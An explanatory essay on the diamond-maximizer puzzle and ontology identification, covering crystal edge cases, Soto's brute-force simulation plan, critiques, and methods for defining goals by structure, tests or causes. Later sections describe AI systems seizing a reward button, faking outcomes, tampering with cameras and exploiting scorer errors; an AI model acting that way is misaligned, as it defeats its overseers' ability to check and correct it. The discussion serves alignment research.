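Surface atoms matter least. Zhu's *Vibrational spectroscopy identifies the bond asymmetry of hexagonal diamond* (2026) gives the bond length in ordinary diamond as 1.541 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A perfectly cubic one-carat stone (0.2 grams) would be just under 4 millimetres across and have roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁵ atoms on its surface, or one in seven million. In a cube two nanometres across, about a quarter of the atoms would be on the surface. A diamond maximizer would therefore prefer large crystals to diamond dust, which is not a serious failure.

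Defects cause the definition to exclude a few more carbon atoms. In a nitrogen-vacancy centre, a nitrogen atom replaces one carbon atom and the site next to it is empty. *Nitrogen-vacancy centre in lonsdaleite* (2025) describes the kind found in ordinary diamond, where the nitrogen atom and the empty site each have three carbon atoms beside them. All six of those carbon atoms are one carbon neighbour short, so the definition excludes them, even though they would ordinarily count as part of the diamond.

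Lonsdaleite, or hexagonal diamond, raises the opposite question of whether something that passes the test is really diamond. Ordinary diamond can be pictured as a stack of buckled honeycomb layers in a pattern that repeats every three layers. In lonsdaleite the pattern repeats every two layers, as Scientific American's *Fresh claim of making elusive ‘hexagonal’ diamond is the strongest yet* explains. Researchers reported finding lonsdaleite in an Arizona meteorite in 1967, but others argued that the samples were ordinary diamond with many defects. According to Zhengzhou University (2026), natural samples are nanoscale grains embedded in meteorites. In March 2026 a team at the university published a method for making millimetre-sized pieces by squeezing graphite at 200,000 times atmospheric pressure and at least 1,300 °C.

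Zhu notes that two recent measurements of synthetic samples disagree about whether one of each atom's four bonds is shorter or longer than the other three. Zhu calculates that it is longer by 0.024 ångströms. The disagreement doesn't affect a diamond maximizer that counts neighbours and ignores bond lengths. It would treat a tonne of lonsdaleite and a tonne of ordinary diamond as almost equally good. *Original Ultra-hard Orthorhombic Carbon allotropes C8 with lonsdaleite-type lon topology* (2025) proposes three further structures in which carbon atoms form a network of tetrahedra, and the maximizer would also accept them. People who wanted only ordinary diamond would need to add a condition about how the layers are stacked.

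The definition misclassifies some of the carbon in neopentane, a colourless gas, as diamond. Each molecule has a central carbon atom bonded to four others, each of which carries three hydrogen atoms. The central atom passes the test, so one fifth of the carbon in the gas counts as diamond. This mistake would not mislead a maximizer with a limited supply of carbon, because a thousand carbon atoms give only 200 that count when made into neopentane, but 1,000 in the interior of a large diamond crystal. Yudkowsky had asked only that the highest-scoring arrangement be recognisable as diamond, and the definition seems to meet that condition. The original definition, with three neighbours, misclassified graphite, and that error did affect the maximum.

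All these cases could arise in AIXI-atomic's own world model, since they involve only atoms and bonds. Designers could find them before switching the agent on by running the counter on known substances. They could not find the isotope problem this way, because the old model has no neutrons and represents both carbon-12 and carbon-13 as type-6 tokens. The question of which should count arises only with the new theory, possibly after the designers have stopped monitoring the agent.

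About 1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, so a one-carat diamond would contain about 10²⁰ carbon-13 atoms. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and its atoms turn into nitrogen when they decay. In 2024 the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the University of Bristol made a battery from carbon-14 diamond, according to the Authority's *Diamonds are forever*. Carbon-14 has a half-life of 5,700 years, after which half the atoms in a pure carbon-14 diamond would still be carbon. But an atom counts as diamond only if it and its four neighbours are all still carbon, and the chance of that is (1/2)⁵, or one in 32. A maximizer that scores diamond by how long it lasts would therefore avoid carbon-14, even if its definition accepted every isotope.

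### Borderline cases as value judgements

The definition covers isotopes because its author knew about neutrons and wrote "any number" of them. An agent whose goal mentions only "carbon" has no such instruction, and Arbital argues that no further facts would supply one. The agent might know that carbon-14 has two more neutrons than carbon-12 and forms the same chemical bonds, and still have to decide whether a carbon-14 atom is the kind of carbon it wants.

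Yudkowsky compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of whether people should care a lot about what happens to it. Someone who had met only humans and rocks could use "person" without difficulty, but might then learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Yudkowsky describes chimpanzees as able to plan and feel empathy, but with a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language (the kind that can nest one phrase inside another). Everyone might agree on these facts and still disagree about whether chimpanzees are people. Any new definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would decide whether they are, even if its author hadn't thought about chimpanzees. Rebinding a goal can therefore involve a value judgement, and people consider a very wide range of things when making this one.

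The two cases have the same form but very different stakes. If a diamond maximizer rejected carbon-13, an atom in a natural diamond would count only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12. About 99% of carbon atoms are carbon-12, so about 95% of the atoms in the diamond would still count. The agent could recover most of the loss by sorting isotopes before making any crystals, and it would still fill the universe with diamond. A wrong decision about chimpanzees could condone enormous suffering, and there would be no comparable remedy.

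Arbital also suggests that a formal part of the problem might be separable from these judgements. One could ask how an agent should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope, or how to ensure the goal attaches at least to carbon-12. The agent could then identify borderline cases and refer them to its programmers. For diamonds this is a good reply to the chimpanzee argument, since about 99% of natural carbon is carbon-12 and an agent limited to that core case would still do nearly everything its designers wanted. The reply is weaker for "person", because the beings left out of the core case might matter a great deal. For either concept, someone still has to solve the core case, and AIXI-atomic went wrong even on ordinary carbon-12.

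### Models with several levels of detail

A real agent has too little computing power to list every atom in its surroundings. Yudkowsky expects it to use a multi-level map, a world model that describes the same things in more or less detail as needed. The agent would think about the shape of an aeroplane's wings when working on aerodynamics, about atoms when doing chemistry and about nuclei when designing a reactor. It would know that the wing is made of atoms without representing each one.

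Rebinding might be easier if the agent's map of the world has several levels. Suppose the agent has a high-level concept of diamond as a certain hard, sparkling material, connected to the lower-level description "carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms". When it discovers nuclei, the lower-level description changes, but the high-level concept can stay the same. The agent could keep a goal about the material and use the map to work out what the material consists of. People coped with Tennant's discovery in a similar way. This wouldn't settle the isotope question, because carbon-12 and carbon-13 diamonds both fit the high-level concept.

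To build this into a goal, designers would need a theory of how an agent should assign and update probabilities across the levels. Yudkowsky thought in 2015 that nobody had proposed one, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Arbital suggests starting with only two levels and mentions half adders as a possible test case. A half adder is a circuit that adds two binary digits. One level of the map would describe the sum, and the other the gates inside. The agent should be able to leave the lower level partly blank, handle uncertainty at both levels, and learn from evidence which two-level map is right, instead of relying on a programmer to connect the levels by hand.

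The same need for economy can break a goal even when the agent's physics stays the same. To represent a one-carat diamond in the original token format, the agent needs 10²² tokens, each followed by a list of neighbours. It will probably find a shorter description eventually, such as "ordinary diamond crystal, 0.2 grams", with a note of any defects. This description may be just as accurate for every purpose the agent has. But the counter searches for type-6 tokens followed by four others, so its count for the same stone falls from 10²² atoms to zero. If the agent goes on to store every stone in the short form, the counter will return the same constant for every plan that involves them, as it did for quantum universes.

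An agent could make this kind of change early, as part of ordinary learning, so Yudkowsky expected designers to face the unknown map before the unknown territory. He also counted ontology identification among the problems they were more likely to avoid in practice. The programmers might be able to read each update to the world model before the agent acts on it, or routine updates might not change the level of the model that represents diamond.

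## Specifying the agent by brute-force simulation, and the charge that the puzzle is artificial

The designs described so far give the agent a world model and then try to attach a goal to it. In *Brute-forcing the universe* (2022), Martín Soto proposed skipping the second step. People would write a physics simulator, use it to calculate how much diamond every machine they could build would eventually produce, and then build the machine with the highest total. Nobody would have to find the diamonds in the winning machine's world model, because the simulator would count the diamond. Soto developed the idea from an exercise that Soares and Vivek Hebbar had set for applicants to a training programme in alignment research.

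### From a simulator to a machine

Physicists have no single theory that covers both quantum mechanics and gravity, so they would write the simulator mostly in terms of molecules and larger things, and enter measured behaviour wherever they couldn't derive it. The simulator can run a huge number of different universes. To narrow them down to ours, the physicists enter rough facts, such as what the universe was like seconds after the Big Bang, or that a certain region contains between five and ten billion things resembling humans. They also place reliable sensors around the Earth and enter exact readings, such as the concentration of a gas at a given place and time. The computer runs every plausible starting state forward for billions of years and discards any that conflicts with these facts and readings. Soto expected many universes to remain, nearly identical around the Earth but differing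 in, for example, the velocity of a molecule three billion light years away.

The score of a machine design d is then an average over the survivors:

S(d) = Σ_i w_i · D(u_i(d))

where u_i(d) is the history of the i-th universe after someone switches the machine on, w_i is that universe's weight, and D is the amount of diamond. This has the same form as V_world, but here the physicists choose the format of the universes, so they can write a D that fits it.

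The candidate designs are all the possible contents of a supercomputer's memory. A memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible contents, and the search tries them all. It also tries each design in slightly altered copies of the surviving universes, giving less weight to copies with more alterations. Soto included these copies to make the search favour general intelligence. A design that relied on the exact position of some distant molecule would fail in most of them, while an agent that observes its surroundings and adapts would do well. A machine smaller than the Earth also has no room for a detailed script covering the whole universe. Soto concluded that the simulator has to be right only about basic facts of physics, diamonds and the Earth.

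The winner might not be an agent. Soto gives the deliberately absurd example of a pattern that makes any human who sees it care only about diamonds and become clever enough to spread across the galaxy making them.

### Soto's list of problems

Some of Soto's numbered problems concern running the search. The filter might leave no universe, or several very different ones (problem 1). The physicists would then check for faulty sensors and wrong facts, revise the laws and try again. This cycle might never end (problem 2), but Soto expected it to, because physicists with unlimited computing power could work out the consequences of any theory. He guessed that it might end fairly quickly or take many decades. The simulated universe would also contain the computer running the simulation, which would have to simulate itself, and so on without end (problem 4). To avoid this, Soto would seal the computer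 and the new machine inside a box, have the simulator treat the box as nearly empty until it opens, and only then insert the finished machine into the simulation.

Problem 3 is how to count diamond in a simulation that may be no finer than molecules. Pärnpuu's classification has a category for such problems, which arise from a model's granularity. Soto preferred a hybrid simulator that switches to a rough atomic model wherever it finds a lot of carbon, though he warned that this might not work. Otherwise, the simulator could recognise diamond by its large-scale properties, or by a rule that a certain material put through a certain process becomes diamond. He admitted that with such a rule, the search might find a machine that maximizes the process, and would miss any unfamiliar way of producing the same crystal.

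How much this matters depends on problem 5, which worried Soto most. A universe simulated for billions of years may contain intelligent beings, and some of them might realise they are in a simulation and try to influence the people running it. In the final search, each simulation outputs only its diamond score, so these beings can only raise or lower that score. If they raise it by making more diamond, the designers have no reason to object. But the score has to be accurate, because the search covers so many designs that it is likely to find any exploitable error, even without malicious beings.

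Suppose the simulator counts as diamond any hard, transparent solid that is almost pure carbon. The search would then pick a design that makes 1,200 tonnes of a glassy carbon that passes this test over one that makes 1,000 tonnes of real diamond. Soto's answer was to make the test strict, so that it may miss some diamonds but never accepts anything else. This is the right way to err, because a maximizer can avoid making the kinds of diamond that don't count. However, the strict test already available, which checks whether a carbon atom has four carbon neighbours, needs a simulation that contains atoms. Soto's confidence in the score therefore depends on the hybrid model that he described as speculative.

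The earlier search, for the right universe, is riskier because physicists have to examine what the simulations contain. Soto imagined them finding a universe whose stars spell out a message from God threatening them with Hell unless they stop. He also thought that if the computer is a physical machine, the first search anyone ran on it would probably turn up something that took over the computer. He tentatively suggested stopping as soon as a design reached, say, 80% of the diamond that physics allows, hoping this would happen before the search came to anything dangerous.

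Soto conceded the remaining problems. The physics is fixed once the search for a machine begins, so a design that exploits some undiscovered law to make more diamond will do badly in the simulation and won't be selected (problem 6). The machine almost certainly won't bargain with agents it can never meet, which would require reasoning about what they would do (problem 7). The plan also assumes that mathematical laws can describe reality almost perfectly (problem 8). He gave the idea about a 30% chance of working if his list contained every important problem. He thought it very likely that he had missed some, so his overall figure was at most 15%.

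### Where the physicists' knowledge comes in

People contribute to this plan at nearly every stage.

| Part of the plan | What people supply |
|---|---|
| Laws of the simulated universes | Current physics, mostly at the scale of molecules and above |
| Choice among universes | Rough facts about the Earth, its inhabitants and the early universe |
| Sensor readings | What each sensor measures, and where it is |
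| Diamond count | A test for diamond written in the simulator's own terms |
| Response when nothing fits | Corrected facts or new laws |

Ontology identification, the fourth row, is manageable only because of the first. The designers wrote the simulator, so they know what it contains, and the unknown map doesn't come up, at least in the part of the plan where the counting takes place.

The last row is an improvement on AIXI-atomic, which could never reject its own physics. If Soto's filter returns nothing, the physicists learn that their theory is wrong while they can still do something about it. The plan may also work with an incomplete knowledge of physics. If the simulator predicts accurately how molecules behave, a machine that makes diamond in the simulation should start making it in reality too, whatever lies beneath the quarks.

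The machine may later discover physics that the simulator lacked. The search has tested it only in universes with laws that people already knew, and the random alterations change the state of those universes, not their laws. The search could therefore give the same score to a design that would rebind its goal sensibly after such a discovery and to one that would stop pursuing real diamonds. Soto's plan assumes that ontology identification is not a problem for the simulator, and it does not solve the problem for the machine.

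He also sketched a version that relies less on current physics. The computer would search a very broad class of mathematically possible universes for any that contain the sensors' stream of data. The physicists could no longer enter facts about materials or planets, because those would have to be translated differently for each kind of universe. Someone would then have to work out what diamond is in whichever universe the search found, so the original problem returns as soon as people stop supplying the ontology.

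Soto wondered in a footnote whether it was cheating to consult the computer repeatedly, with humans revising the physics in between. The statement of the puzzle doesn't settle this. His plan is legitimate, though unlikely to work, if the task is to get diamonds by any means, but if the task is to write a program that copes with physics its programmers didn't know, the plan leaves out the part that people found confusing.

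### A definition from crystallography

A shorter proposal on LessWrong relies on human knowledge even more openly. Its author specified diamond in terms of crystal structure and isotope ratios, and added a causal condition about how the future would differ if events diverged at some point with everything else unchanged. The specification also allowed for faster-than-light travel. The author accepted that it might contain mistakes, but argued that there could be only finitely many and that a crystallographer, a geologist and a jeweller could help find them, along with an AI that had no interest in maximizing diamond and could ask probing questions. The author added that some people write specifications like this for a living, including for situations in which somebody is trying to get around them.

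The finished definition would go into a hand-programmed, practical approximation of AIXI that uses a language model as one of its tools. Such a planner has an explicit slot for a utility function, so its builders could aim it at diamonds or at anything else. The author considered this an extremely easy way to build something that might kill everyone, and thought people should fill the slot with a goal such as finding out what humans want. The author granted that a system trained with the definition as its reward might learn to pursue something else.

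In a discussion of whether the method would work outside familiar contexts, the author asked which part of it depended on one, since most of it was crystallography. People who know about neutrons can settle the isotope question in advance, which partly supports the author's point.

But the slot takes a function that reads the planner's world model and returns a number, and a document about crystals isn't such a function. Something has to connect the word "lattice" with the right part of each hypothesis. The language model might do this if the planner's hypotheses were written in a form it could read, but AIXI-tl doesn't restrict its hypotheses in that way. The language model's judgement of what counts as diamond would then be under the same pressure as Soto's score, because a strong planner would look for plans that the language model rates highly by mistake. Debugging the document with a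 jeweller wouldn't remove those mistakes, because the language model makes them when it interprets the document.

### The charge of artificiality

A commenter on the original Arbital page objected that the puzzle itself may be at fault if the simplest attempts at a diamond maximizer all begin with someone writing down what the world is made of. Archived copies of the page omit the commenter's name. The argument resembles doubts Christiano expressed elsewhere, but he may not have written it.

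The objection began with a passage about an AI that asks its programmers for help when it is unsure how to reinterpret its goal. The goal would then have to define "programmer", and Yudkowsky worried that the AI might look for programmers made of carbon atoms and find only quantum fields. The commenter thought this misunderstood indirect specification, in which the designers describe a process for finding out what is valuable, such as consulting certain people, rather than the valuable things themselves. According to the commenter, the serious proposals of this kind defined the AI's behaviour directly in terms of its perceptions, without first picking out a programmer in a particular ontology. The commenter also argued that if the AI's physical theory changed, it could relearn what a programmer is by the method it first used, though more probably its beliefs about programmers would simply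 adjust along with its other beliefs.

Six months and several discussions later, the commenter still considered the objection serious, and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently arrived at much the same response, though this is a second-hand account of his view. The commenter now argued that diamond is so easy to define that it tempts people to write down a model of the world and say which part of it is diamond. According to the commenter, everyone agreed that this approach was a dead end for human values, and it was nearly as obvious a dead end for diamonds, so the real reason for studying the problem had to be something else. The people at MIRI whom the commenter had pressed on this all fell back on a subtler justification, which the commenter had never seen written out in public. The commenter accepted that there was some real problem about getting agents to care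 about things in the world, but found the diamond puzzle a very strange way to attack it.

The Arbital page contains part of an answer. It lists, as one benefit of understanding the problem, another reason not to write a utility function by hand, an approach its critic also rejects. Yudkowsky's notes raise a dilemma about the use of perceptions. Suppose the AI identifies its programmers as whoever types at a particular keyboard. Then anyone who takes over the keyboard becomes a programmer, and replacing the keyboard leaves the AI with none. A definition that still works after the equipment is replaced has to refer to the people using the equipment, and the AI must again find those people in its world model. The commenter would presumably reply that a capable learner does this anyway. It may well do so in forming its beliefs, but the designers still have to write a goal that refers to what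 the learner has found.

The same disagreement was central to a longer exchange about learning human goals. One participant argued that any workable method would have to deal with ontology identification along the way, so a special solution was of little use. The harder problem was inferring goals from imperfect human behaviour, and the approaches this participant knew for avoiding it would also avoid ontology identification, because they state everything in terms of what humans would do or say. A researcher working on ontology identification answered that even a partial solution would help with concrete physical tasks, but after the discussion leaned towards looking for methods that didn't need one. A third participant defended such problems as a way to understand intelligence in general mathematically, whether or not they were part of the safety problem.

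Relying on human judgement is also difficult, because people can judge a plan only by what they are shown. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) called it a central problem that a plan may look good on camera only because the cameras have been tampered with. The diamond and the taped-over webcam are a simple example of this problem. So at least this part of the puzzle is not an artefact of choosing an easily defined goal.

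### Whether to assume unlimited computing power

An engineer on LessWrong objected to the goal itself, arguing that anyone who wanted diamonds could give an AI small tasks, such as laying out a factory, ordering the equipment and cleaning a particular machine, and let people check each step. Someone explaining MIRI's position agreed that a sane developer would work like this, using the weakest AI that could do each job. The diamond puzzle was a test of understanding, never a plan for a product. A solution would suggest that researchers had become less confused about how to aim powerful reasoning at a target, and they might then build real systems from parts that are easier to test and limit.

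In the engineer's discussion, someone also asked whether the problem would become easy if the machine could maximize any physical structure, provided it was always the same structure in the real world and not an internal measurement that used to correlate with it. The answer was that this would probably be easier but was still unsolved. On this view, much of the difficulty would remain even if nobody cared which structure the machine maximized.

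Assuming unlimited computing power is supposed to expose such confusion with little effort. The page *unbounded analysis* gives the example of a programmer who has read a philosopher's account of the "ideal goodness" of a chess move. The programmer writes the code that displays the board and accepts moves, using random numbers for goodness in the meantime, and discovers only at the end that nobody ever said how to calculate it. Trying to sketch the program on a whiteboard would have revealed the gap much sooner. There is the same kind of gap in the symbol D in "the amount of diamond in program q". Exact definitions also make arguments easier to settle. Once Hutter had written down AIXI, critics could charge that it would seize its own reward channel, and nobody could reply that they had meant something else.

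The method can also mislead. An idealised solution may be a long way from a usable one: Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 47 years after Shannon described perfect chess, and programmers needed several new ideas in between. Worse, the idealisation may remove the confusing part of the problem. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. If the agent can simulate the successor exactly, it can check what the successor would do. But it then has to be larger than the successor, so it can never build an equal, and the solution doesn't show how to trust a mind one can't fully predict. The recommended response is to identify what the idealisation removed and add it to the problem as a new requirement.

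Soto's plan is a good candidate for this treatment. It simulates the consequences of every design exactly, but it leaves out the requirement that the program handle physics its authors didn't know. Soto accepted that nothing of his approach would be left without the impossible computer. He thought he had still learned from the exercise that searching a sufficiently large space is dangerous in itself. He also suspected that reasoning about a computer with no physical existence, in a puzzle about the physical world, could distort people's intuitions without their noticing.

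Another critic, writing about models of human thought, called AIXI's unlimited computing power a form of cheating. The critic argued that real minds have limited resources, and that models with similar limits explain facts about them that look merely irrational under unlimited models. This could matter for diamonds, because a mind that can't track every atom has a reason to form a high-level concept of diamond, and AIXI has no such need. AIXI's hypotheses may therefore be harder to interpret than the world model of any machine people could build, in which case the puzzle exaggerates the practical problem. But favoring shorter descriptions can also cause failures, as it did when a shorter description of a crystal broke the token counter, so the argument doesn't show that limited agents are safe.

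In a comment on Yudkowsky's statement of the task, Christiano suggested a different idealisation, a world full of hypercomputers that can answer questions about one another's behaviour, with some randomness in the answers. Agents in such a world would have to reason about equals and about themselves, but they would never run short of computing power. Christiano thought this would capture much of what Yudkowsky cared about without including the whole problem of building an AI.

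The charge of artificiality succeeds when AIXI-atomic is used as an argument about alignment in general, because its failure matters little to someone who never meant to write a list of the world's contents. AIXI-tl's failure is harder to dismiss, because its designers wrote no physics at all. Like AIXI-tl, an indirect specification starts from sensory data. Its defenders expect a learner to find what lies behind its perceptions, and they may be right, but they had not written the program either. To write it, they would have to say how a goal can refer to the cause of a picture when the designers can label only the picture.

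## Defining diamonds by their causes, effects and structure

A goal can refer to the cause of a picture only if the agent's world model contains causes that a designer can look up. AIXI-tl's programs may not contain causes in a readable form, and although AIXI-atomic's atoms are readable, they turned out not to exist. Arbital suggests something in between called a transparent prior, which is a set of hypotheses in a format that lets designers look up objects and causes but is flexible enough to explain any sense data a computable world could produce.

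### Causes that a program can look up

Arbital's example of such a format, which it calls unrealistic, is the dynamic Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend only on its direct causes, so the probability of a complete state of affairs is a product of table entries:

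P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π_i P(x_i | direct causes of x_i)

A dynamic network repeats the diagram at every time step and adds arrows from each step to the next. In a model like this, "the cause of this picture" has a definite meaning. A program can start at the variable for the picture and follow the arrows backwards, perhaps to the light at the lens and then to a stone.

Yudkowsky expected that these networks could represent any computer with limited memory, though he had no citation for it. One way is to make every memory cell a variable and draw arrows to it from the cells whose contents one step earlier determined its own. But this means the format can fail when the simplest network that predicts the webcam's images describes a computer running a physics simulation. The arrows then lead back from the images to memory cells, and the diamond is again hidden in the program's data.

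Arbital's proposal is therefore to use a richer language, with objects, causal relations and categories arranged by similarity. The hope is that the simplest hypothesis that fits the data might then already contain a category for diamond, say number 803,844 on its list. This is plausible because a model of a world with many diamonds can be shorter if it describes their common features only once. But it is still only a hope, and the later theory of natural latents is partly an attempt to find conditions that would justify such hopes.

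### Searching for a structure

Even with a readable list of categories, the designers wouldn't know beforehand which number diamond would have, so they could write a program that searches for it by its structure. Arbital's sample description uses three kinds of small thing, X, Y and Z. The program looks for a larger thing, W, which is made of six of each and shares Xs with four other Ws arranged around it in a tetrahedron. In today's physics, X is the electron, Y the proton and Z the neutron, but the description doesn't need their names. Whenever the agent revises its world model, it runs the search again and pursues whatever the search finds.

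If the agent discovered that a proton consists of three quarks, the search would still work as long as the new model represented protons as groups of quarks. The search would find nothing in AIXI-atomic's universes, where atoms have no parts, but designers can program an agent to stop and raise an alarm when a search has no match. That is better than how AIXI-atomic fails. Its token counter returns zero when applied to a model of quantum fields, and the agent treats that zero as a fact about diamond.

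The description specifies "six Zs", meaning six neutrons, so it admits only carbon-12. Arbital also mentions a looser version, "things that are bound to four similar things", but that would admit crystalline silicon, whose atoms have the same arrangement as those in diamond. Both versions accept diamond made of antimatter, because six positrons around six antiprotons and six antineutrons also have the right structure. Designers who know some physics can add conditions for these cases, but not for cases that arise only in a theory nobody has thought of yet.

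The search also gives the agent something new to exploit. If the agent could make the search pick out sand, it might score well without making any diamond. Arbital's research agenda lists two results that a full analysis should establish, but Arbital doesn't prove them. The agent must have no motive to change the world to influence what the search identifies, and it must treat the boundaries of its goal as a historical fact that its future choices can't affect.

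### Testing for diamond by its effects

Designers who are unsure about diamond's structure could instead describe what diamond does. Jewellers have long used tests of this kind, but imitation diamonds have made them less reliable. *Synthetic Moissanite* (Nassau, McClure and colleagues, 1997) examined a new imitation made of silicon carbide and compared it with older ones such as cubic zirconia, a form of zirconium oxide.

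| Property | Diamond | Synthetic moissanite | Cubic zirconia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness (Mohs scale) | 10 | 9¼ | 8 to 8½ |
| Refractive index | 2.417 | 2.648 and 2.691 | 2.150 to 2.180 |
| Density relative to water | 3.52 | 3.22 | 5.56 to 6.00 |
| Result on a thermal tester | Diamond | Diamond | Not diamond |

A thermal tester presses a heated tip against the stone and measures how fast heat drains away. Diamond conducts heat extremely well, at about 2,000 to 2,200 watts per metre per kelvin according to *Diamond Screening Instruments*, while cubic zirconia reads below the tester's threshold. "A clear stone that drains heat this fast" was therefore a good working definition for telling diamond from the older imitations, but it fails for moissanite. The testers respond to thermal inertia, for which Nassau and colleagues give overlapping ranges of 0.55 to 1.7 for diamond and 1.6 to 4.8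 for moissanite. All 23 of their moissanites registered as diamond on every thermal tester they tried. Some testers still make this mistake, according to *Does Moissanite Pass a Diamond Tester?*, a guide from the jewellery retailer Brilliant Earth updated in August 2026.

Other tests do distinguish moissanite from diamond. Moissanite floats in methylene iodide, a liquid of density 3.32, and diamond sinks. Moissanite also has two refractive indices, so it splits light into two rays and the edges of its back facets look doubled under magnification. Makers cut the stones at an angle that hides the doubling from anyone looking straight down through the top.

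C3, the company that sold the moissanite and had Nassau on its board, also built a tester that detects it by checking whether near-ultraviolet light passes through the stone. The tester can't reliably identify diamond on its own, because it gave the "diamond" signal for nearly every other colourless gem in the study. According to its instructions, it should be used only on stones that have passed a thermal tester. Diamond was the only material in the study that passed both tests.

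A designer could keep adding tests, which may be enough for a jeweller, but a maximizer's goal is defined by the list, so anything that passes every test is as good as diamond. C3 planned to sell moissanite at 5% to 10% of the price of comparable diamonds, so an agent with a fixed budget and only the thermal test could buy ten to twenty times as many stones by choosing moissanite. With both tests, it would have to look for something else. Nassau tried a thin piece of real diamond cemented onto a block of moissanite. The C3 instrument detected it because the moissanite underneath absorbed the ultraviolet, but a test that examined only the surface would presumably have missed it.

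### The cause of the picture

Instead of describing diamond, the designers could show the agent examples and let it work out what they have in common. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* gives the example of a teacher showing an AI a strawberry through a webcam. The teacher means that something that caused the pixels is a strawberry, not that the pixels themselves are one.

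But a picture has many causes, and so does its label. Suppose a jeweller puts objects in front of a camera. Light from each object reaches the lens, the camera's sensor registers it, and a computer saves an image file. A worker looks at the file and at the jeweller's laboratory notes, then types "diamond" or "not diamond". The first thousand examples are 500 well-lit diamonds and 500 lumps of coal, all correctly labelled. At least five concepts fit these examples perfectly:

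- the object is a diamond (stone)
- glittering light travels from the object towards the lens (light)
- the sensor registers a glittering object (camera)
- the saved file shows a glittering object (file)
- the worker types "diamond" (label)

More coal and more well-lit diamonds wouldn't help to choose between them. The designers need examples in which the chain breaks.

| Added example | What the worker types | Concepts it rules out |
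|---|---|---|
| Coal, with an old photograph of a diamond saved in place of the new file | Not diamond | File |
| Well-lit diamond, lens cap on | Diamond | Camera, file |
| Diamond in a dark room | Diamond | Light, camera, file |
| Well-lit moissanite, correctly identified in the notes | Not diamond | Light, camera, file |
| Well-lit moissanite, with forged notes | Diamond | Stone |
| Coal, and the worker hits the wrong key | Diamond | Stone, light, camera, file |

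After the first four examples, only "stone" and "label" remain. The fifth and sixth rule out "stone", which was the right answer. No labelled example can rule out "label", because the agent tests each concept by whether it matches the labels. Forgery can cause such labelling errors. *Synthetic Moissanite with Fraudulent GIA Inscription* (*Gems & Gemology*, 2020) describes a 1.02-carat moissanite submitted for grading with a forged inscription from the Gemological Institute of America. The institute's routine tests exposed it, but a less careful labeller would have entered "diamond".

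Yudkowsky discusses this difficulty in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. A teacher points at a strawberry by pressing a button, and the AI may learn about the button instead. In his example of a mistaken label, a user slips on a banana peel and accidentally marks a scarf as a strawberry. Strawberries can't explain that label, but a good enough model of the control room can. The further a concept lies along the causal chain from strawberry to label, the more of these accidents it can explain.

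The agent could allow for some errors, of course, and prefer the simpler concept. Suppose that 1% of the labels are wrong. In 1,000 examples, the concept "stone" plus a 1% error rate is worse at predicting the labels than a concept that gets every one right, by

1,000 × [0.01 · log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 · log₂(1/0.99)] ≈ 81 bits

Under Solomonoff's weighting by length, "stone" remains more probable if the perfect concept takes more than 81 extra bits to describe. An accurate account of the worker's habits, the forgers and the keyboard would take far more than that. But after 100,000 examples the threshold is about 8,100 bits, and it keeps growing with more examples while the length of the account stays the same. So a preference for simplicity keeps the right concept more probable only while there are few labels or the agent can't yet predict the mistakes.

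Yudkowsky considered forbidding the agent to use any concept that passes through its model of the labeller. He worried that the agent would reproduce the forbidden concept as a very complicated property of the object that happens to match whatever fools the labeller. An algorithm might prevent this by keeping everything it learns about the labeller in one part of the model, or by limiting how complicated the concept of the object can be. He thought the problem was hard but not hopeless, and suggested trying it on a toy system with a simulated labeller who makes regular mistakes.

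### Goals about the environment

Clean labels can also stop being enough once the agent can do more. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes an AI that is meant to put an apricot on a plate, and a person who presses a reward button when they see one there. Let E₁ be 1 when there is an apricot on the plate, and R be 1 when the AI receives the reward. During training, limits on the AI's actions ensure that R = E₁. Later the designers lift the limits, and the AI can get R = 1 without an apricot, for example by making a fake one or seizing the button. An ordinary learner would probably produce apricots in the first phase and use these tricks in the second. A successful design would keep pursuing E₁ and use its new freedom to do so more effectively.

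One approach is to identify E₁ while the AI is passive and can't interfere with its signals, and then fix that variable as the goal. Another is to train the AI not to tamper by telling it when it has cheated, then withdrawing that signal to see whether it still avoids tampering. Yudkowsky thought the second was easier to try with existing software but less likely to solve the underlying problem. An AI that has learned only to avoid its own tampering may not keep pursuing apricots when somebody else interferes with the button.

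MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a research agenda by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch that included this problem among eight lines of work. The agenda's example is a sandwich. A person puts one in a room while the system watches, and the designers record the state G that the system's world model assigns to the room. The system then tries to reach states similar to G:

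U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖²

Here φ summarises a very detailed state s as a short list of numbers, and the formula measures the distance between two such lists. The measure works only if φ puts a real sandwich and a fake one far apart. The agenda proposes choosing a φ that is good for predicting what the system would observe after various possible actions. A photograph of a sandwich, with a rock of the right weight on the scale, may give the same readings as a real sandwich from the camera's current position. The readings would differ if the system moved the camera, so choosing φ for its predictions favours one that distinguishes the two.

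This fails against a perfect delusion box, because no later action would reveal the difference. The agenda proposes looking at the moment just before the system enters the box, when it could still turn back and see that there is no sandwich. Suppose φ places that moment at distance 10 from the real sandwich, and the designers allow φ to change by at most 1 per time step. φ must then place the state inside the box at least 9 away from the sandwich. This blocks a sudden illusion, but the bound disappears after ten steps, so a system might still enter the illusion gradually.

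A method from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses several sensors to pick out one point on a causal chain. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates it with a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Two sensors, A and B, sit 25 cells apart on its path, and each fires on about 0.1% of time steps. If they fired independently, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A about once in a million steps. This actually happens about once in ten thousand steps, because gliders pass through both sensors.

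Scientists who don't know what a glider is could define it as whatever explains that correlation. But the whole explanation includes how gliders normally form, so a glider from an unusual source wouldn't count. ARC therefore tries to identify the latest common cause of the two readings, since the glider causes both and comes after whatever produced it. ARC has informally proposed a way to search for such a cause but says it isn't sure the proposal will work.

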